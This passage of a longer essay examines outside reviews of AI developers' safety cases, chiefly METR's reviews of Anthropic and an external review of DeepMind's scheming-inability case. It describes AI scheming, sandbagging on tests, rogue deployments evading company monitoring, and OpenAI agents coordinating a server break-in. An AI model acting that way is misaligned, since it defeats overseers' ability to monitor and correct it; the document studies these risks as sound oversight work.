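In May 2026 METR reviewed one section of a broader Anthropic risk report from February. In that section, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, and any less capable Anthropic model, had a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D). One worry is that AI systems able to do researchers' work could make AI advance much faster.

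METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Most of Anthropic's tests for this risk had become too easy for Claude, so the case rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so all 16 could have chosen it even if they thought the chance was 40 per cent.

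METR also thought that the survey might have nudged people towards reassuring answers. It opened by telling staff that Anthropic would use it to help decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and the key question appeared under a heading about abilities that "we don't expect to see". METR's earlier trials with software developers had made it doubt that people can judge how much AI affects their own work. Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument, because ruling out full automation would not rule out AI speeding up research dramatically while people still chose the overall direction.

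Five of the 16 staff surveyed had at first given answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic contacted them, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR had already listed this follow-up as a minor issue in March, because staff might have felt pressure to change their answers, and had repeated that all five changed them. By May it had learned from Anthropic that one of the five, whom Anthropic had counted as a no, had never directly answered the question.

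METR raised this error as a significant issue in its original May review. It had missed the error in March and found it only when it re-examined the same evidence for a different report. This is a reason to have the same reviewers return, as F1000Research asks, and also to have someone new check the evidence for anything the first team missed.

METR still accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the months Opus 4.6 had been in public use without credible reports of it automating any important field of research. In March, METR had also drawn on several weeks of public use, but had said only that it would have been less confident without that evidence.

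Months of safe deployment are reasonable evidence, but they aren't available to a reviewer who must advise on whether to deploy a model. If METR had reviewed the same section before Opus 4.6 was deployed, it would probably have had to reject the conclusion or ask for much more information.

METR's labels partly hide how serious the criticism was. METR found no critical issues in May, as in March. But it labels an issue critical only if the issue makes it disagree with the main conclusion, and outside evidence had already persuaded it that the conclusion was right. METR acknowledged that without this evidence it might have labelled some issues critical. Because the burden of proof is on the developer, reviewers of safety cases should report separately on whether the developer's argument supports its conclusion and whether the system seems safe. METR did so in its summary, but the labels alone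 don't show it.

METR again wrote two versions of its review and again pointed readers to the original. This time the second version covered a text that did not exist yet. METR removed one significant and one minor issue because it expected Anthropic to correct the survey result and to add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements. Both edits were easy to make, but crediting a developer for a promised correction is riskier than crediting it for one that readers can see. F1000Research's rule of reviewing only published versions would have prevented METR from doing this.

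Anthropic could have vetoed this review but did not, and it made no redactions. So an outside reviewer that depended on the developer's cooperation still published a finding that the developer's argument was inadequate. By then Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered, so publishing the review may have harmed the company less than it would have in February.

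### The August report

Anthropic published its next report, *Risk Report* (2026), in August. Its section on misalignment, the risk that models pursue goals their developers did not intend, sets out eight numbered claims, two of them with four sub-claims each. This makes it easier to see what the conclusion depends on. The section also includes Claude's review of the argument, which is not independent because Anthropic built Claude.

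*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is the only review in the series that METR's reviewers signed by name. Beth Barnes founded METR, so at least one of the reviewers was unusually secure in criticising a developer. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight".

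Anthropic could still redact or veto the review, but it did neither. The reviewers made small changes after hearing its comments and reported that their conclusions had not changed. They had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced new arrangements for independent evaluators, and they expected different terms in future. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, covered the review in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) under a heading about METR questioning the report's methodology. One signed review is not enough to show whether naming the reviewers made their criticism milder, and their limited access would also make it hard to compare with the other reviews.

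Both Anthropic's management and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect part of the company's board, can request an outside review. The Trust had not requested one for the August report when Mowshowitz wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*. A review that the trustees commissioned would be somewhat more independent than one that management arranged.

METR published a second review on 5 November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

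*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) apparently describes that threshold. Under a policy in effect since July, Anthropic counts progress as dramatically accelerated when its models are improving at twice their fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speed-up. Whether the speed-up was just above or just below twofold therefore mattered a good deal for what Anthropic told the public.

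In the public report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite and gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private version that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

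The public wording was defensible if taken literally, and a reviewer who had not seen the private version would have had little reason to challenge it. This is perhaps the best example in the series of what confidential access can achieve. METR could tell the public that the company was more uncertain than its report had implied, and the redaction right did not prevent this.

The finding came 113 days after the date it referred to. An early warning loses much of its value in that time, especially if the concern is that AI progress is speeding up.

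With October left aside, the verdicts compare as follows.

| Review | Main verdict | Strongest criticism |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | The risk of sabotage is low | The model might misbehave in ways that the tests would not reveal |
| March 2026 | The risk of sabotage is very low but not negligible | The tests may miss problems, and there is little evidence of the upper limit of the model's abilities |
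| May 2026 | The risk is very low, but the report does not establish this | The main evidence was a survey that could not rule out a substantial chance |
| November 2026 | The risk was low in July | The models may already have crossed an early warning threshold |

METR accepted that the risk was low in all four cases. That may well be correct, and its criticism of the arguments became sharper over time. But we cannot infer from these reviews what would happen if METR concluded that a deployed model was dangerous. Anthropic would then have a much stronger reason to use whatever rights it had, and METR would have more to lose by publishing.

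### The assessment of research speed at Anthropic

The November review came out of a larger project, in which METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published the results of that project separately on the same day. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment from Anthropic, but it gave them free use of its models for the work.

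The reviewers had much more evidence than the text of a report. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists test results for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, employee surveys, and interviews with about 15 employees, compared with one interview in METR's pilot a year earlier. METR still did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

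METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on clearly specified tasks. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year.

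The public could read these conclusions in full but not most of the evidence for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is a plausible safety reason as well as a commercial one, and readers cannot tell how much each contributed to a particular redaction.

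METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it could not describe some of the missing evidence clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. Readers still knew where most of the gaps were, which they would not have known if Anthropic had also controlled what METR could disclose about the redactions.

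They could still check how certain the headline figure was. METR published several estimates based on an index that combines a model's results on many ability tests. Anthropic uses its own version of an index developed by Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
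| Anthropic's index, other reasonable methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

If the table's figure of 1.1 is right, Anthropic's progress has barely sped up. METR offered two possible readings of the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would make the recent improvement look too large, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests.

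Outsiders could also compare the result with other public evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, found it consistent with Anthropic's and OpenAI's own statements and with publicly visible progress. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) This support is useful, but it isn't independent of the companies, and it is much weaker evidence of how much of the acceleration AI had caused. On that question, readers mostly had to rely on METR's judgement.

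METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. This ambiguity makes the redactions matter more, because other experts might have read the evidence differently. Open review exists partly to let them try, but only the METR team and people inside Anthropic could see this evidence.

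METR's other work inside AI companies was sometimes less secretive. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and reported that, except where it noted otherwise, none of the companies had withheld anything important to METR's conclusions. The November project dealt with how fast a company's research was moving and why, which is closely tied to its commercial secrets. More access gave METR better evidence, but the public could see a smaller share of it.

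The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described Anthropic as developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but omitted that the finding was limited to well-specified tasks. Much of METR's evidence came from tasks with clear answers, and Lorica notes that it is unclear how well the result applies to messier work.

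The day after the assessment appeared, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, published a firmer verdict under her own name. She had not worked on the project or seen the unredacted version. She judged from the public text and Anthropic's policy that the company appeared to have already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR had called this plausible in its review for the models of July. Anthropic had said in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

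The two verdicts refer to different dates, so they don't necessarily conflict, and Cotra said she was not speaking for METR. Still, her post shows that someone with a tie to METR was willing to sign a stronger criticism than METR had published. She had no confidential information to protect, so Anthropic had nothing to redact.

According to Brinsa, most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast, which suggests that some disagreed. METR is the only named author, so readers don't know whom to ask about the dissenting view.

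## Reviews written from public documents alone

Cotra reached her verdict on Anthropic using only public documents, and other outsiders have reviewed AI developers the same way. These reviewers don't need permission or sign a confidentiality agreement, and they can publish whatever they conclude, but they see only what the developer has chosen to publish.

### The DeepMind safety case

In May 2025 Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model was almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. The argument had two halves:

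- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, which is roughly an understanding of its own circumstances and how to use them.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. The evidence is its poor performance on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

If both halves hold, DeepMind does not have to prove that the model has good goals, which would be much harder.

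Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, tested this argument almost entirely from the published text. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or about four person-months. Between them they knew about safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and model testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. Mary Phuong of DeepMind clarified the main claim before they started, and DeepMind could comment on a draft near the end.

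Each member of the team first read the case alone and wrote down any doubts. The team then checked its scope and logic, modelled the system and the ways it could cause harm, and weighed the test results. Finally, they wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. They set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that confirms it.

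The team's pooled notes from the first reading already contained many of the final objections. They also contained a few good points that nobody had time to develop, such as that DeepMind seemed to switch between arguing that the model could not scheme and arguing that human oversight would stop it. Several experts reading separately for a few days might therefore find much of what this team found in three months. Barrett and colleagues think that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information.

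### What the reviewers found

The reviewers could not tell what the safety case was for. Google DeepMind cited it in the model card, the short public document describing Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests that it played some part in the decision to deploy the model. But the September 2025 version of the company's safety policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework*, calls the capability levels for misalignment "exploratory and intended for illustration only" and attaches no criteria for acceptable risk to them. Google DeepMind (2025) also wrote that it reviews safety cases before an external launch when a model reaches a critical capability level. According to the model card, an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached even the alert threshold, so the launch may not have required a safety case. The reviewers nevertheless applied the standards for a deployment decision, which would be too harsh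 for an exploratory research paper.

DeepMind also did not define "severe harm". In another paper it had written that society, not DeepMind, should decide which harms are severe. The reviewers answered that a developer must at least state what scale of harm its safety case covers. Drawing on a New York law and British government guidance, they defined severe harm as a single incident that costs more than $1 billion, kills more than 100 people or causes thousands of casualties.

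Their most important objection concerns the first half of the argument. DeepMind reasoned that a model would need exceptional stealth because people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. It labelled its evidence for this "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting that oversight had worked in the past. They offered two counter-examples:

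- In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone.
- In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million.

Nobody at CrowdStrike or Knight Capital needed stealth, because each company's ordinary controls failed to stop an honest mistake. CrowdStrike is much the better example, because Knight Capital lost less than half of the $1 billion that the reviewers require for severe harm. Both failures were accidents at other companies, so they are weak evidence of how DeepMind's staff would handle deliberate sabotage. But DeepMind stated its premise about people in general, so one clear counterexample is enough to refute it. DeepMind could narrow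 the premise to deliberate harm under particular controls, but it would then have to describe those controls.

The second half of the argument depends on the tests, and the reviewers found that these provide less evidence than their number suggests. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness pose much the same problem, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests. They think that only two of the five stealth tests provide meaningful support. Overall, they judged that the results moderately support the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly support the broader claim that the model lacks them in real use, where it may have other tools, a memory and more information about its surroundings. These ratings are judgements rather than calculations, and the two people who produced them found the exercise valuable for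 thinking through the evidence but its outputs "not directly useful".

The review lists 20 defeaters and marks ten of them as doubts that DeepMind had already raised about its own case. One was that a model might deliberately do badly on a test. DeepMind maintained that the safety case would still hold for the near future, but did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why it was acceptable. The reviewers consider this gap enough to stop the case from supporting a deployment decision. They gave no formal verdict, but on F1000Research's scale their review would probably amount to Not Approved for a deployment case, and perhaps Approved with Reservations for a research paper.

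### Missing from the paper or missing from the company

Anyone who reads the paper closely can see some of these faults. For example, the main claim in DeepMind's diagram is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", while most of the text concerns only harm through scheming. In other places, an outsider can see that something is missing from the paper but can't tell whether DeepMind has it.

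| Subject | Gap visible in the published paper | Question only DeepMind can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | No stated decision that the case supports | Did DeepMind rely on it when deploying the model? |
| System | No clear boundary around "the model" | Which tools, memory and safeguards did it have in use? |
| Setting | "Internal deployment" left undefined | Who could use the model: DeepMind's staff, or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees? |
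| Oversight | Threat modelling mentioned but not supplied | Does the threat modelling exist, and how well do the controls work? |
| Tests | No answer to the worry about deliberate underperformance | Did DeepMind check for it? |

Barrett and colleagues usually distinguish between what a developer has not done and what it has not published. For example, they write that they had no access to the missing engineering documents, "if the associated artifacts exist". But in one counter-case they state without qualification that DeepMind used no measures against deliberate underperformance. An outsider can usually establish only that a paper describes no such measures. By contrast, METR was able to question Anthropic privately, and uncovered a problem with the training that the company had overlooked.

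Many of the questions in the table do not involve trade secrets. DeepMind could probably explain in a paragraph which decision the case supported, who could use the model and what it meant by severe harm. On F1000Research, it could have posted that paragraph beneath the review.

DeepMind does not seem to have published a reply or a revised safety case. According to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page, the company issued version 3.1 of its framework on 17 April 2026, six days before the date on the review. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes how that version merged misalignment with the risks of automated AI research and added a section on governance and a glossary. DeepMind may have seen a draft of the review by then, but there is no sign that it made these changes in response. The reviewers do not seem to have changed their findings since.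 The International Conference on Machine Learning's 2026 listing for *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* has the same abstract as the April preprint.

A revision might have had little point by April, because the review appeared almost a year after the safety case, and DeepMind had said that the case also covered immediate successors to the model within four months. Readers of DeepMind's paper today have to know that the review exists and search for it, whereas F1000Research would show the two together.

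### What seven signatures add

All seven authors signed the review and published a short list of who did what, so readers can see that Robin Bloomfield helped to develop Assurance 2.0, the method the team used to judge DeepMind's case. Some of the objections partly reflect that method. For example, the reviewers fault DeepMind for arguing that the absence of either ability is enough, a form of argument discouraged in guidance Bloomfield co-wrote. It is useful to know where the objection comes from, but it may still be right, since relying on a single missing ability leaves no margin for error.

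The review does not include a statement of competing interests, which F1000Research would have required, so readers have to look for ties themselves.

The reviewers have no obvious commercial reason to go easy on DeepMind, and they criticise its central argument. But they are also very polite. They call the case an "excellent example", thank DeepMind for publishing it and attribute its gaps to the state of the field. Signing the review may have encouraged this, but the reason they give is that they did not want to discourage developers from publishing.

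They do not think a safety case needs the same kind of signature. If a developer uses the case to justify deployment, they recommend listing the organisation, not individual employees, as the author, because the organisation is responsible for the decision and criticism can be uncomfortable for the people involved. This would probably make it easier for employees to admit weaknesses, but it would also remove the personal responsibility that seems to have made some British audit partners more careful. A developer could get some of both benefits by publishing the case under its own name and also naming the executive who approved it.

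### A named panel with unnamed remarks

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, reviews whole companies instead of single safety cases. For the summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, its staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings. Seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F in up to six areas, including risk assessment and governance. Anthropic came first with a C+, and DeepMind came third with a C.

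The evidence is mostly public, plus a survey of the companies. The institute acknowledges it cannot check what companies tell it and has to assume their official reports are true. It also struggles to tell a company that does little about safety from one that discloses little. DeepMind's C+ for risk assessment therefore does not help someone judge whether the scheming case is sound. The experts do raise some of the same concerns as Barrett and colleagues, such as companies not explaining how they choose which risks to test for. The two reviews are not fully independent, because the institute uses indicators developed by SaferAI, a non-profit where one of the seven authors, Henry Papadatos, works.

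The institute names the seven experts, who include the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Sneha Revanur, the founder of a group that campaigns for AI regulation. But it keeps their individual grades confidential and attributes their comments only to "one reviewer" or "one panelist". Readers can check the panel's expertise and conflicts of interest, but they can't ask Russell why he gave a particular grade, or find out whether a C means that everyone gave a C or that some gave a B and others a D. Not every expert graded every area, so a grade may come from only a few of them.

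Some of the unattributed comments are blunt. One expert wrote of "gaping holes" in xAI's risk assessments, and another called Anthropic's plan for the most extreme risks "sensible but entirely inadequate". The experts might have written the same under their own names, but the trials of signed review suggest that at least some would have given milder grades. I would still prefer signed reviews for a safety case, because a review is valuable mostly for detailed objections that the developer and other experts can follow up with the person who made them.

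The Index reaches many more people than a technical review does. *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP carried by Digital Journal, led with the ranking. Letter grades are easy to report, but they can suggest more precision than the process supports. The institute lists OpenAI's score of 2.28 as a C in its table and as a C+ in the text.

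### Comments that nobody asked for

Anthropic's pilot sabotage report also drew unsolicited comments on forums where many people use pseudonyms. One commenter summarised the report, agreed that current Claude models did not pose a catastrophic risk, and picked out three of the nine routes to catastrophe where Anthropic's evidence looked weakest. The commenter warned that the simple tests Anthropic relied on would no longer be enough once models could fool them. The commenter also wanted more people to read such reports and say whether they agreed.

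This kind of review is quick and requires nothing from the developer. It can also build on the formal reviews, as this commenter did by copying the list of routes from METR's review. But commenters don't have to read the whole safety case first, and Anthropic has no duty to answer them. Forum commenters can easily miss a serious flaw that takes a week to find.

A pseudonym protects people who work at the developer or might want to, but it also hides those ties from readers, who can't tell a disinterested engineer from a competitor's employee. This matters less when readers can check an objection themselves. If a pseudonymous commenter points out that nine of eleven tests are nearly the same, anyone can open the paper and count. But if the commenter writes that the remaining risk is acceptable, readers have to rely on that person's judgement, and it helps to know who the person is.

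Reviews based on public documents need signatures less than METR's reviews do, because METR relies partly on evidence that readers cannot check. A public review system could reasonably accept pseudonymous objections to the published text but require names from anyone who gives an overall verdict or relies on private information.

### Does criticism discourage publication?

Barrett and colleagues reasonably worry that published criticism might make developers less willing to share their safety cases. DeepMind published a more explicit argument than most of its competitors and received 39 pages of criticism. It had volunteered half of the listed defeaters itself, so a cynical developer might decide to volunteer fewer next time. The reviewers gave DeepMind some credit for candour by marking which defeaters it had raised first, and they could have given it more by making the same distinction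 in their summary.

However, DeepMind had already received harsher criticism over the same model for publishing too little. In April 2025 Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that Google had released the model without the safety information it had promised governments. In August, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), a group of British lawmakers called the delay "a troubling breach of trust" and complained that the eventual model card lacked detail on outside testing. DeepMind replied that it stood by its testing and reporting and was keeping its public commitments. The campaign group PauseAI, which published *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* (2025), organised a protest.

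That pressure may have had a small effect. According to PauseAI's timeline, Google added a mention of "third party external testers" to the model card on 28 April but did not name them. A courteous technical paper is a fairly mild consequence of publishing a safety case, compared with a letter from lawmakers and a protest.

There is little direct evidence on whether criticism deters developers from publishing. DeepMind released a later safety report, the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, in November 2025, but that was before the review came out, so it isn't evidence of how DeepMind reacted. Anthropic kept publishing risk reports after METR had criticised them, but it had agreed to those reviews and could veto most of them. A company that never agreed to a review might react differently.

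The Index offers weak evidence in the other direction. Only five of the nine companies answered the summer 2026 survey, and they were the five with the highest overall grades. This is partly because answering counts towards the grade and gives the experts more information. After receiving a D in the previous edition, xAI did not answer, for the first time since the Index began, and its grade then fell to an F. It may have decided that taking part was not worth the effort, or it may have had unrelated reasons. Four of the nine companies still have no published safety framework, so bad grades don't force a company to disclose more.

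I think criticism is more likely to deter developers from publishing where publishing is voluntary and they lose little by staying silent. Asking reviewers to hold back would be a poor solution, because a safety case that nobody may criticise does little to assure the public. It would be better to make it harder for developers to stay silent, for example by having regulators or customers expect a published case, and to give developers credit for doubts they disclose themselves.

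### Open argument, restricted evidence

Barrett and colleagues favour some form of open review even when part of the evidence has to stay confidential. They want developers to publish the structure of the argument, its assumptions, limits and thresholds, and at least some of the evidence. A developer that withholds evidence, such as details of its security systems, should state that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted outside reviewers. Those reviewers should have more access when the decision is more serious.

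At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, Google and other companies already committed to sharing with their home governments the details they cannot share with the public, Fortune reported. In December 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) described a partnership with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and said it also works with independent experts. However, giving a government body access counts as open review only if the public learns what that body concluded.

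The DeepMind review is good evidence for the open half of the proposal because the team reached its main objections without confidential material. The team could not find out how much confidential access would have changed its conclusions, so the review is weaker evidence for the restricted half.

Someone also has to decide which reviewers to trust with confidential evidence, and if the developer decides, it can choose people who are unlikely to cause trouble. A partial remedy would be to let outsiders review the public text first and publish their questions. A reviewer with access could then report, under their own name, which of those questions the confidential evidence answers. The developer might still pick a friendly reviewer, but that reviewer would find it harder to ignore a difficult question that was already public.

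## Money, access and jobs that tie AI reviewers to developers

The people a developer would trust with confidential evidence often need something else from the developer. An evaluator may want to test its next model, sell it services or work there one day, and an employee wants to keep their job. Some direct evidence now shows how these ties affect reviewers in the AI field. It is clearest for access, because METR has described the effect on its own work.

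### Access instead of fees

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments or model evaluations. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it access to their models and free tokens, the units AI companies use to measure usage. METR also uses the tokens for its own research and engineering, so a company that cut it off would disrupt that work as well as the review of the company's models.

METR seldom evaluates a model without the developer's permission. Its list of published evaluations has 15 entries from March 2023 to September 2026, and 12 of them, including every entry on an American company's model, were partnerships with the developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download.

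METR could test a released model as an ordinary paying customer, and it says it occasionally evaluates models without the developer's help, but it would learn less that way. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI also supplied a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought, which an ordinary customer would not expect to see. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its post that, as a condition of this access, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post because of the sensitive information involved. Readers can therefore allow for the review, but they can only guess what METR would have written without it.

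### What METR left out of its Frontier Risk Report

Five weeks earlier, METR had published its *Frontier Risk Report* on better terms. None of the four participating companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) had a right to approve the public text. METR published the unflattering conclusion that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have made one highly robust against the companies' defences.

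The exercise was a pilot, and METR acknowledged in a footnote that it had not designed it to hold companies firmly to account. It ran roughly like this:

- Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI.
- METR wrote a private report for each company.
- Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish.
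- METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication, as a notice and not for approval.

Until a company approved the release of its information, it could "exit silently", meaning it could leave for any reason without METR telling the public. Since the private reports came before that approval, a company could apparently read METR's findings about itself and then decide whether to stay. If a fifth company had joined, learned that its monitoring was much worse than it had thought, and left, the public report would have described the other four accurately, but readers would not have known that the worst case was missing. On F1000Research, an author who dislikes the first review can't remove the article.

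METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies and acknowledged that this dependence shaped the pilot, giving the silent exit as an example. It also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and it did not mark where the companies had removed some interesting supporting details. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on the main assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

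Cutting a weak and marginal claim is the least serious of these choices, since any careful editor would do it. Avoiding comparisons harms the public more, because a regulator or a customer would want to know if one company controls its agents much less well than the rest. The silent exit is the most serious, because it could have changed which companies appeared in the report.

METR stood by its claims and conclusions. It called the pilot an excellent step towards a process that others could repeat, and wanted clearer standards in future for what companies must disclose. A reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation, which is probably true. The reader also wrote that METR had held back unflattering claims to preserve its relationships. That goes further than METR, which said the claims it dropped were also weak and not very relevant.

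This is good evidence that a tie affected an AI review, since METR had little to gain from admitting it. But METR admitted only to an effect on its procedure and on what it chose to include. Without seeing the omitted claims, outsiders can only infer whether the tie also softened METR's judgement of the risk. F1000Research asks reviewers to declare competing interests, but not to say what those interests led them to leave out. A review system for safety cases could ask for both.

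### The case against METR's independence

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access much like an employee's. He compared this to the way regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered no, arguing that METR was too close to Anthropic, had too few staff and held only authority that Anthropic could revoke. Gyges found the proposal so suspicious that it looked like an attempt to evade oversight.

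Gyges quoted METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some AI company staff. An accountant would usually have a conflict of interest after living with or dating someone at the company under audit. Gyges thought METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic if it had to meet the accountants' standard.

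This objection is fair, and signing reviews does little to answer it. A public register lists drug companies' payments to American doctors, but none records who shares a house or a circle of friends with an AI developer's staff. Readers therefore depend on what reviewers choose to declare, and METR declared such ties only in general terms in the passage Gyges quoted. None of this shows that friendship has changed any of METR's verdicts, but Gyges's argument doesn't require it. Accountants have to avoid such ties whether or not anyone can prove harm.

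In October, after Gyges wrote, six METR evaluators began working inside Anthropic, according to Boero's (2026) article *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* on the French technology site Clubic. They have access comparable to an employee's, and Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Six people can investigate a few questions thoroughly, but they could not watch everything a frontier developer trains and deploys, so what they choose to examine, and who influences that choice, will matter a good deal.

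The argument about authority is strongest against the comparison with banking. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisor for writing a critical report, but Anthropic could end METR's access. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) makes the more modest claim that evaluators make the company's accountability more verifiable without reducing it. Reviewers can do that without a regulator's powers. F1000Research's reviewers can't order an author to do anything either, but they can always read the next version of the article because it is public. METR can read the next internal risk report only if Anthropic lets it.

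Gyges's title is still too sweeping if a "check" includes publishing findings a developer would rather not hear. In May, METR found that one of Anthropic's arguments did not adequately support its conclusion. It also investigated OpenAI after OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names the three people who did the work, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and described how the agents had used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a hack lasting several days.

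OpenAI had already disclosed the break-in, so the three were not revealing a secret that could have ruined the company. But they still signed an account of a serious failure at a developer whose cooperation their employer needs. This and the signed review of Anthropic's misalignment argument in October show that some reviewers who depend on access will sign criticism. The two cases don't show how many others would, or whether these reviewers would sign something much more damaging.

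### Evaluators with other business

Anthropic announced on 18 September 2026 that Accenture, a large consulting firm, would also place evaluators inside Anthropic. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work and will try to make models misbehave, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays for this directly. Accenture also has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

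If Accenture wrote a harsh report, it could therefore lose the evaluation work and face awkward questions about why its own staff rely on Claude. The report might also hurt its income from helping other organisations deploy AI. Anthropic presents this deployment experience as an advantage, because Accenture knows how businesses use AI in practice. That is reasonable for questions such as how an office worker might misuse a model, but the experience is less relevant to whether a model would sabotage safety research.

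The two companies also each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. An evaluator that invests so much alongside one developer will want the relationship to last, even though the money is neither Accenture's fee nor payment for a favourable report.

Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that money for evaluators should come from a common pool or from government, and said it was paying directly because neither arrangement existed yet. Companies rarely criticise their own contracts this way, and readers can take it as honesty, but it does not weaken the incentive. A common pool would also solve only part of the problem if each developer still picked its own evaluator, a choice the Gujarat experiment took away from the plants.

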